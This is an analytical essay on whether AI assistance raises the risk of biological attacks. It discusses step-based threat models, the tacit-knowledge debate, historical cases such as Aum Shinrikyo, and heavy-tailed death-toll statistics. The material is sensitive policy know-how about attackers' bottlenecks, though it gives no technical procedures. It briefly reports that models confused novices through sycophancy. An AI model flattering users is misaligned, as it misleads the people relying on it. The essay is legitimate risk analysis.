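In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) applied this reasoning to biological attacks to find out whether the many actors with few resources or the few with many resources pose the greater danger. Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Cassidy Nelson is at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

In their model, an attack requires passing several independent steps. Each actor has a single quantity, "power", that determines its chance of passing each one. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for very weak actors to close to one for very strong ones. One parameter sets how difficult the step is, and another sets how sharply the chance rises as power approaches that difficulty. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

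They conclude that if an attack happened, a highly powered actor would probably be behind it, even though low-powered actors are far more numerous. Each extra step cuts a weak actor's chance of success by a large factor and barely affects a strong actor's, so enough steps cancel out the weak actors' advantage in numbers. For example, suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing each step, one strong actor has a 95% chance, and all of them try once.

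| Number of steps | Expected successes among 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes for one strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

With ten steps, a success is about 100 times as likely to come from the strong actor as from all the weak ones together. With six steps, the two are equally likely, and with three, a success is far more likely to come from the weak actors. The second conclusion of *Who Should We Fear More* is that low-powered actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

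In this model, AI could make weak actors slightly better at every step, or it could remove some steps by doing them for the user. In the example with ten steps, a 1.2-fold gain at every step multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by about 6, but the strong actor remains 16 times as likely to succeed. If AI instead removes five of the ten steps, the weak actors' expected successes rise about 400-fold and exceed the strong actor's. An AI agent that carries out parts of a project could therefore matter more than a chatbot that slightly improves its user's performance at every step, even if the chatbot produced the larger uplift in a trial of one step.

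Sandberg and Nelson conclude that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. If the S-shaped curve is steep, anyone capable enough to have a chance at the hardest step is almost certain to pass the others, so the product model behaves much like the weakest-link model.

Michael Montague, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that the most destructive attacks include one step at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither biotechnology nor AI has made that step easier. If so, only well-resourced actors with harmful intent could cause a global catastrophe, and uplift for novices would hardly matter to that risk. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but their main result also points to powerful actors, so the disagreement is smaller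 than he suggests. His figure for the difficulty is a theoretical estimate, and he offers his model because empirical data are lacking.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors. It holds that bioterrorism is rare mainly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This view is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's model if AI shortens the chain enough, but it also depends on how many people have the motive, which the model does not establish.

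Others think the focus on individuals has gone too far. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which argues that concentrating on a lone virus terrorist leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

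The same models apply to defense. Guerra recommends adding friction along the whole pathway through control of information and materials, early detection, and a rapid response that identifies the attacker. In the product model, four measures that each halve the chance of success at a different step cut the overall chance to a sixteenth. In the weakest-link model, a measure at an easy step achieves nothing unless it makes that step harder than the hardest one. Sandberg and Nelson make the related point that the steps must be difficult enough and hard to bypass.

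### Is hands-on skill the binding step?

Many sceptics believe that attackers fail because they lack tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily pass on in writing. If so, a chatbot that supplies written instructions does not help with the step where attackers fail.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, is the leading proponent of this view. According to a summary by her employer, George Mason University (2024), she argues that policy experts wrongly borrow a framework from nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. For biological weapons, she argues, the main difficulty is knowledge, and even thorough civilian expertise does not easily carry over. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says people concluded that the weapons are easy to make because the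 equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how individuals, teams and organisations hold tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills that they may not know they have, and others can learn these only by working beside them for a long time. Teams have knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Organisations have working habits that help or hinder learning. The article's main evidence is historical. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had extensive instructions and samples from the designers of an anthrax weapon, but it still needed five years and a visit from a team of the designers' colleagues to produce the weapon.

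She also argues that an attack needs integration, meaning that people with different skills must make the stages fit together over time. Covert programmes usually start with little relevant expertise, and secrecy pushes them towards forms of management that impede learning. She therefore objects to drawing conclusions about a whole attack from studies that test one stage. That objection applies to both alarming and reassuring results.

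Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes a similar case about individuals, arguing in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from mentorship at the bench and includes muscle memory and sense memory, which AI models do not learn from text.

Götting, by contrast, argues that much of what people call tacit knowledge may be within a model's reach. He cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and introduced in 2025 to test practical troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3, a model from that year, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it. Götting suggests that humans call this knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, whereas a model does not. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* cites the same test as a sign that AI could turn amateurs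 into capable threats. Richard Moulange, Nelson's colleague, took a similar view in his interview with 80,000 Hours, which discusses "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Harvard's Belfer Center also describes the substitution model when it says that AI models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience".

The two sides partly mean different things by tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some of it into words, and a question-and-answer test can measure only that part. A high score shows that a model can often diagnose a problem someone has described to it. The person must still notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only 5% to 7% of either group completed the core tasks, which suggests that beginners often fail to turn good advice into good work.

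But the trial is weaker evidence about people with training, who already have the hands-on skill and may lack only the right diagnosis. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley grants that AI may help experts diagnose and address problems in their experiments, though they would still need to test its suggestions. Her historical evidence is also limited because it comes from state programmes that were trying to produce weapons at scale. A small group with a more modest aim might need fewer steps, but it might also find each remaining step harder because it would have fewer people to learn from.

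Before today's chatbots existed, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson took a position between these two, arguing that information and communications technology had already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. If AI continues that process, the step that limits attackers may move to whatever the technology handles worst, such as manual skill or team coordination, rather than disappear.

Attackers may also fail at a step that has nothing to do with knowledge. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown says that with so few cases it is hard to know whether knowledge is the barrier. The number of doctorates shows that ability alone rarely leads to an attack, but not that the few people with the motive also have the ability. If most of them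 lack it, AI that supplies it would help at the step where they fail.

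## Were past attackers close to succeeding?

The argument that a small average uplift could greatly raise risk depends on there being would-be attackers who fall just short of the ability they need. A little good advice might change the outcome for them, but it would do much less for someone who is far short or who could already succeed alone. Only a few past cases are well documented, and in none of them was the attacker clearly just short of being able to succeed.

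### Aum Shinrikyo

Before it released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent several years trying to make biological weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed that effort through interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their study, describes the programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* as the most extensive known by any non-state group.

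The cult had far more people and money than a lone attacker. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties. Righetti estimates that it spent roughly $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

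The cult produced large amounts of material and released it in and around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1993, but Bleek finds no sign that the releases harmed anyone. Of its unconventional weapons, only the chemical ones killed people. Its nerve-agent attacks of 1994 and 1995 caused 20 deaths, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on its launch of Danzig's study.

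Several obstacles held back Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. Its head had trained in a related field and lacked hands-on experience of the work. The cult avoided ordinary suppliers for fear of discovery. Senior members ran the projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions made the cult shelve its programmes several times. In 1990, for example, they arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its facilities because it expected a raid. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere discourages sound scientific judgement.

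### Would advice have helped the cult?

Some of this suggests that modest help could have changed the result. The cult had the motive, the money and scientifically trained staff, and it kept returning to biological weapons after each failure. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which a loaded chamber eventually comes up. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling did as much to defeat it as the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. An AI model might also make up for a missing specialism, since it can answer questions from a neighbouring field as readily as from the user's own.

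Other evidence suggests that the cult was a long way off. Bleek calls its failure "over determined", meaning that several obstacles could each probably have stopped it. The cult also ignored its own evidence, going ahead with a release after its tests had shown no effect. Asahara himself concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Members who told him what he wanted to hear might not have done much better with an AI adviser, especially one that flattered them. Transformer reports that in exercises at Google and Anthropic, models confused novices partly through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

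If an attack is a chain of steps, both readings can be partly right. Suppose, using invented figures, that Aum faced four obstacles and had a 20% chance of getting past each, for an overall chance of 0.16%. Advice that supplied only the specialism it lacked, and so doubled its chance at one obstacle, would have raised the total to 0.32%. Advice that doubled its chance at all four would have raised the total to about 2.6%, sixteen times the original, but the cult would still almost certainly have failed. A large relative gain for a group like Aum therefore need not mean that it was close to succeeding. The gain would matter more if there were many such groups, but researchers have not found another non-state biological programme on that scale.

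### Attackers who succeeded on a small scale

In 1984, Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh living on a commune in Oregon, contaminated food at restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles to keep local people from voting in a county election. The poisoning made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The group never carried out the larger poisoning it had planned for election day. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services directed the work, and the commune had its own medical laboratory and plenty of money. The group had enough skill for what it attempted, but that was far less demanding than an attack meant to kill thousands.

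The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, had sent them. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a microbiologist with decades of experience at an army laboratory, and he needed little money because he worked alone with his employer's equipment. One version of the letter told recipients to take an antibiotic, so the attacker may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

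| Case | Training | Money | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1993 | A scientist with doctoral studies in a neighbouring field, a doctor, many helpers | Millions of dollars | Several releases, no known casualties | Skill, management, secrecy, police action |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A nurse and a medical laboratory | A wealthy commune | 751 ill, none dead | A modest aim |
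| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably a senior biodefence scientist | Little needed | 5 dead, 17 others ill | Possibly a modest aim |

AI advice would have added little to the Rajneeshee poisoning or the anthrax letters, since the attackers already had the skills they used. Both cases also suggest that some people who can do harm with biology do much less than they could, which is somewhat reassuring about motive, though these are only two cases.

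### Plots that went nowhere

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of incidents in which non-state actors pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which belongs to START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, includes attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots, and early plans that it calls proto-plots. The current version covers 593 events between 1990 and mid-2024 (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*).

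Very few of these events resemble the attack that AI researchers fear. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 used a biological agent. Since 2011, all such attempts have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. Binder concludes that non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. On his account, most people in the record were far below the threshold.

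Binder also counts 32 plots in the database that the plotters are known to have abandoned. In 12 of them, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. A couple in Britain dropped a plan to use a toxin in 2016 and turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to the chemical plot, which the authorities stopped.

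Better advice might have kept some of these plotters from giving up. But people who switch to a bomb when a plan proves difficult seem to want an attack more than a particular weapon, and bombs are still available. AI would change their choice only if it made the unfamiliar weapon nearly as easy as a bomb, which would take more than a small uplift.

Killing several people does not require much education. Binder identifies 12 individuals who each carried out a plot that killed at least five people, 203 in total. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The figures suggest that people who want to kill usually find a method within their ability. They do not show that untrained people can make biological weapons, because they cover every kind of agent in the database, most of them chemical.

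### Why the record is so thin

The record contains too few attempts to rule out a fairly high chance of success. None of the 28 biological attempts in the database caused mass deaths. But even if each had independently had a 10% chance of doing so, all 28 would have failed about one time in 20. The attempts also differed greatly, and many were probably never meant to kill on that scale, so the number of relevant attempts is probably much smaller than 28.

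We also know little about the attackers' training. START has records on 541 individuals but doesn't know the schooling of 393. Of the other 148, more than a third (54) had some postgraduate education. Depending on the unknown cases, the share among all 541 could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Newspapers may be more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one, so the known cases may be better educated than the rest. And a postgraduate degree in an unrelated subject would not put anyone near the threshold.

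Binder's team used only public sources and interviewed nobody, so it relied heavily on what officials chose to tell reporters. About a third of the individuals it recorded operated in the United States. Binder attributes this mainly to the openness of American courts, which suggests that many cases elsewhere never become public.

Failures are especially easy to miss. Japanese police collected samples in 1993 after neighbours complained about a smell from one of Aum's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even then, the authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people, than in the biological programme, which had not. Apparently nobody questioned key members about that programme in detail until Danzig's team did. In Oregon, health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and the attack came to light only a year later,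 when Rajneesh publicly accused his aides.

People who consider a biological attack and quietly drop the idea leave even less trace. Binder thinks it possible, though not demonstrated, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into chemical or biological ones. The argument about small averages depends on these people, and nobody has counted them. Their absence from the record is weak evidence that they are rare, because investigators do find plots that never became attacks, which make up more than half of the events in START's database. If many people had come within reach of a mass-casualty biological weapon, a few more of them would probably have turned up.

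According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. No terrorist has since killed on a mass scale with a biological weapon. The forecasters may have overestimated how many groups were capable or how many wanted such weapons, but we can't tell which from the record. In *CBRN Terrorism*, Binder and Ackerman (2023) warn authorities not to exaggerate the threat, but they also think it might grow as new technology makes such weapons easier to acquire.

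### Novices or experts?

History does not show who is closest to being able to carry out an attack, so people have tried to estimate it from population figures. In March 2026, an online discussion of the trial by Hong and colleagues included a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the chance. The United States has about 300 million people, about 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, so it would have 300 ill-intentioned novices and 0.2 ill-intentioned biologists. The novices' numbers might outweigh the biologists' much better chance of success.

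On these figures, an ill-intentioned biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger. If an attack takes five independent steps, an advantage of about 4.3 times at each step is enough. Without AI, the biologists could therefore easily be the greater danger.

Under the same figures, small gains among novices matter. If AI raised the biologists' chance of success from 10% to 40%, it would add 0.06 expected successes. Raising the novices' chance by one in 5,000 would add just as many, and no feasible trial could detect a change that small. A novice who lacks several necessary skills might gain nothing, though.

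The reply in the same discussion was that experts should be watched first, because they can judge a model's answers and so benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a model can guide a novice through a whole piece of laboratory work, it will have been helping partly trained people past their particular obstacles for some time, so a safety rule that waits for novices to succeed would come too late. Supporters of this view also point out that a scientist led Aum's biological work and that the suspected sender of the anthrax letters was a senior researcher. Transformer reported that models generally sped up experts' research in the company exercises, which fits the claim that experts gain first.

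The two sides are partly answering different questions, because novices could account for most of the eventual danger even if experts gave the first warning. But experts give an early warning only if AI helps both groups in the same way. An AI agent that carried out whole steps could greatly improve a novice's chances but do little for a biologist who can already perform them.

Righetti calculates this in more detail. He divides people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else, and he estimates how many in each group could make a virus and how often such people would try. The table shows the product of these estimates as each group's share of all attempts by capable people, including those the authorities would stop. His AI scenario assumes a much more capable system that coaches users in both laboratory work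 and planning.

| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus, today → with AI | Share of capable attempts, today → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 53% → 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 35% → 69% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 12% → 21% |

On these estimates, biologists with doctorates account for about half of the risk today, and graduates with some scientific training account for most of it once AI is good enough. Comparing complete novices with experts mostly leaves out these graduates. One participant in the online discussion similarly guessed that people with roughly a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI would gain the most in 2027 and 2028.

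The result depends heavily on motive. Righetti assumes that a capable person with a biology doctorate is ten times as likely to try in a given year as a capable science graduate, and thirty times as likely as a capable person from the rest of the population. His AI scenario also doubles the rate of attempts among the two less trained groups. If everyone able to make a virus were equally likely to try, as the cruder calculation assumes, the biologists' share today would be 7% instead of 53%. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often trained biologists want to commit such an attack, and there are only one or two possible examples in the historical record.

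## Why would a single rare success dominate the expected harm?

Most known biological attacks have killed few people or none, so the argument's fourth premise, that one success could cause very large harm, depends on the possibility that a few enormous events cause most of the deaths. It also depends on using expected harm, in which analysts weight each possible outcome by its probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, the same as a certainty of 1,000.

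### How a heavy tail works

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Extreme cases add little on a normal curve, such as that of height, where the tallest 1% of adults make up barely more than 1% of everyone's combined height. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine American heights with the same average but a heavy tail. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

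The distribution in their example is a power law. For deaths, it gives the chance that an event kills at least x people as

P(X ≥ x) = (m ÷ x)^a

where m is the smallest death toll that the law covers and a is the tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. Take m as 10 deaths and a as 1.4. About 4% of events then kill at least 100 people, and 0.16% kill at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes events about 25 times rarer, so events in each tenfold band of size together cause only 40% as many deaths as those in the band below. If a is 1.1, events become only 12.6 times rarer with each tenfold increase, and each band causes 79% as many deaths as the one below.

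| Deaths per event | Share of events (a = 1.4) | Share of deaths (a = 1.4) | Share of events (a = 1.1) | Share of deaths (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 96% | 60% | 92% | 21% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3.8% | 24% | 7.3% | 16% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.15% | 10% | 0.58% | 13% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.006% | 6% | 0.05% | 50% |

If the exponent a is above 1, the deadliest fraction p of events causes a share p^(1 − 1/a) of all deaths. When a is 1.4, the deadliest 1% of events cause 0.01^0.286, or about 27%, of deaths. When a is 1.1, they cause about 66%. The same formula describes wealth. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses an exponent equivalent to a = 1.1 for American wealth, which means the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of it.

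When a is exactly 1, every tenfold band causes the same number of deaths, and because the bands never end, the theoretical average is infinite. Below 1, each band causes more deaths than the last. Real death tolls can't exceed the number of people alive, so the real average is finite, but it depends mostly on events near that limit. With a at 0.5 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, events that kill more than 80 million people cause 90% of the expected deaths, though only about one event in 3,000 is that large.

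Whether a single rare success dominates the expected harm therefore depends on the exponent. At 1.4, the largest events cause harm far out of proportion to their number, but events with fewer than 100 deaths still cause most of the harm. Near or below 1, the largest events cause nearly all of it.

### What the terrorism data show

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, kept by the US National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. It recorded 9,101 deadly attacks, which killed about four people each on average. They fitted a power law to the attacks with at least 12 deaths, using maximum likelihood, a method that finds the curve most likely to have produced the data. The exponent was about 1.4 for the chance of at least x deaths. They report 2.38 because their formula gives the chance of exactly x deaths, which adds one to the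 exponent. The pattern also held for separate types of weapon and for richer and poorer countries.

This tail is heavy, but no single event dominates it. The 11 September 2001 attack on New York, with 2,749 deaths, accounts for about 7% of all deaths recorded in the database.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) estimated how likely an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11 had been. Clauset and Woodard took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed that one, drew 10,000 random resamples from the rest and fitted a curve to each. With a power law, the chance of at least one such attack over the whole period was about 30%, or 35% if they also re-estimated where the tail began. With a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll is normally distributed, it was 11%. The data were not enough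 to tell which curve was right. The two estimates would differ by a larger factor for larger attacks, because the log-normal curve falls faster there.

They also forecast a 19% to 46% chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021 if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4% to 12% chance if there were 400. So the chance of an extreme event depends heavily on the total number of events. These forecasts assume that attacks are independent and that the process behind them does not change. In *Editorial*, her journal introduction to the paper, Paddock (2013) notes that other statisticians questioned the independence assumption and how best to model such rare events.

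The evidence is weakest for the weapons that matter here. The 2007 data include only 19 attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Their exponent is about 0.5, the lowest for any type of weapon, but it is based on injuries as well as deaths. One attack, the release of nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties (96%), and Clauset and colleagues accept that the Tokyo figure is too high. Nerve agents are also not contagious, so the fit is weak evidence about a disease that spreads. Clauset and Woodard add that chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare enough to outweigh their heavier tail. In their analysis by weapon, explosives contributed most to the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September.

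### What the epidemic data show

We have good reason to expect a heavier tail for epidemics because infections multiply. If an outbreak starts with 10 cases and new cases double every five days, the round at day 60 has about 41,000 cases. If they double every four days, it has about 328,000. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that growth rates can have a thin tail while the resulting death tolls have an extremely heavy one.

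*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the early months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. By its estimates, the Black Death caused about 39% of the total deaths, and the four deadliest epidemics together caused about 82%.

They wanted a method in which no epidemic could kill more than the world's population, then 7.7 billion. They first transformed the data so that a toll equal to that limit became infinite, which barely changed the recorded tolls. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, which gave an exponent of about 0.62, and converted the result back to the original scale. With the cap, the average toll for these epidemics is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million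 in the raw data, so by their account a simple historical average understates the risk.

Only about 25 epidemics were above the cut-off, so the estimate is uncertain. The exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7, a range that includes the value for terrorism. Cirillo and Taleb grant that more data might show a finite average even without a cap. But the exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed each death toll by up to 20%, and when they separately dropped up to seven epidemics at a time.

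Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used more epidemics over a shorter period, 395 from 1600 to 1945, though they knew both the duration and the death toll for only 182. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, because it has no fixed upper limit, unlike total deaths. The exponent was 0.71. The number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they let the frequency change over time but kept the shape of the curve the same. By this estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years around 1918.

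| Data | What researchers measured | Exponent | Largest event's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (Clauset and colleagues) | Deaths per attack | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chemical and biological terrorism (Clauset and colleagues) | Deaths and injuries per attack | 0.5 | 96% |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | Deaths per epidemic | 0.62 | 39% |
| Epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | Yearly deaths as a share of population | 0.71 | Does not apply |

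### Is it really a power law?

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics and concluded that they do not establish a power law. He applied Cirillo and Taleb's tests to artificial samples from a log-normal curve, and the results looked just like those for the real data. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but once he included smaller ones, the log-normal curve fitted significantly better. The exponent also rose with the cut-off, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000 and to more than 1 at the highest cut-offs, as one would expect if the true curve were log-normal.

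He also criticises the data. The only epidemic listed between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death. He names ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from the list. Cirillo and Taleb dropped events at random, but this cannot correct for a list that over-represents the largest epidemics.

This matters less for the argument about small averages than it might seem, because a log-normal curve can also have a heavy tail. Corral says that the risks from one can be enormous. He considered how many people an epidemic should be expected to kill in total if it has already killed a million. Past epidemics that reached that size averaged 21 million deaths. The log-normal fit gives about 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives infinity. All three figures are far above a million, but they differ too widely to provide a single number for a risk estimate.

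Corral also thinks a power law is plausible in theory. In a simple model of contagion, an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and may grow without limit if each infects more than one. People's reactions to a large epidemic tend to push the average back towards one. At exactly one, the model produces a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

### What a heavy tail means for uplift

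Suppose, using invented figures, that small biological attacks kill five people a year in total, and that each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million. The large attack then accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI doubled the number of small attacks, it would add five expected deaths a year, but if it raised the chance of the large attack by a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000, it would add 100. No trial could directly detect an increase of one in 100,000 in the chance of an attack.

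The comparison depends on the starting chance of the large attack. If that chance were one in two million, small and large attacks would each account for five expected deaths a year, and if it were lower, small attacks would account for more. So the argument requires a reason to think the chance of catastrophe is not extremely small, and a heavy tail in some other set of events does not provide one.

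One way AI might raise the expected harm is by making success more likely. If successes became 20% more frequent and the new ones resembled the old, expected deaths would rise by 20%, and so would the expected number of events above any given size. Marani and colleagues found a similar effect for natural epidemics. They estimate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 would recur about every 127 years instead of every 400.

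Or AI might make each successful attack deadlier. If it doubled the death toll of every attack, expected deaths would double, as long as the tolls stayed well below the cap. But the chance that an attack kills more than a given number of people would rise by a factor of 2^a, which is 2.6 when a is 1.4 and only 1.4 when a is 0.5.

Help that made the worst attacks deadlier but left ordinary ones unchanged would lower the exponent, a. If attacks kill at least 10 people and a falls from 1.4 to 1.2, the average death toll rises from 35 to 60, but the chance of at least a million deaths rises tenfold. Trials that count how many volunteers complete a task measure only the likelihood of success, so they would miss help that made a bungled release like Aum Shinrikyo's deadlier.

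The assumption that new successes would resemble old ones is also doubtful. If AI mainly helped people who could only manage small attacks, the number of attacks might rise sharply while expected harm hardly changed. If it mainly helped the few who could cause a catastrophe, expected harm might rise by much more than the number of successes.

### If the tail is so heavy, why have attacks killed so few?

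Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a review that listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which together caused one death. It also listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. A sceptic can fairly conclude from this record that the danger is minor.

But these 66 incidents, like the 28 attempts in START's database, are too few to rule out a real chance of catastrophe. If each had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would have been 1,000 deaths per incident, yet there would still have been about a 94% chance that none of them caused such a disaster. The record fits a chance of zero equally well, so it isn't evidence for the heavy tail either.

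States have done more damage with biological attacks than terrorists have. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. No deliberate attack is known to have caused a pandemic. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* argues, in response to the historical objection, that terrorists' past failure to use advanced technology does not prove that they won't use it in future. That is right, but it shows only that such an attack is possible, and expected harm depends on how probable it is.

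Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that there is no historical record of catastrophic biological attacks. One of their substitutes is a "naive" extrapolation, which extends the line using an exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism. On that basis, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. In Clauset and colleagues' work, the same exponent comes from 19 attacks, the worst of which had about a million times fewer casualties. Those 19 attacks cannot show that the line stays straight that far. The extrapolation also assumes one attack a year, a rate that includes incidents in which nobody was hurt, whereas the fitted law starts at one casualty.

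### Do natural epidemics tell us about attacks?

Natural epidemics provide more data, but from a different process. Cirillo and Taleb's list includes only epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths, so the curve fitted to it describes how deadly an epidemic becomes once it has reached that size. An attacker would first have to cause an epidemic that large, and the curve doesn't estimate how likely that is. Using the curve for attacks therefore requires multiplying it by that unknown probability.

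Medicine and public health have also changed. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and everything after 1945, to study how diseases spread without such interference. Their curve may therefore overstate what would happen in a country with good hospitals and rapid vaccine development. Corral says that statistics from older epidemics have limited use today unless people repeat the mistakes of the Middle Ages.

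The natural record could also understate the worst case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that evolution may limit how dangerous natural diseases become, and that deliberate modification might not be subject to the same limits. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, simulates large numbers of possible epidemics instead of fitting a curve to history alone. This lets it include modern conditions but makes the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

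### When the average is unstable

Even if a power law were the right curve, the average death toll it implies could depend mainly on the assumed maximum for a single event. The table shows the average for events with at least 10 deaths, first with a maximum of 80 million deaths and then with a maximum of 8 billion.

| Exponent | Average, cap of 80 million | Average, cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
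| 1.4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 88 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 159 | 205 |
| 0.7 | 2,700 | 10,900 |
| 0.5 | 28,000 | 283,000 |

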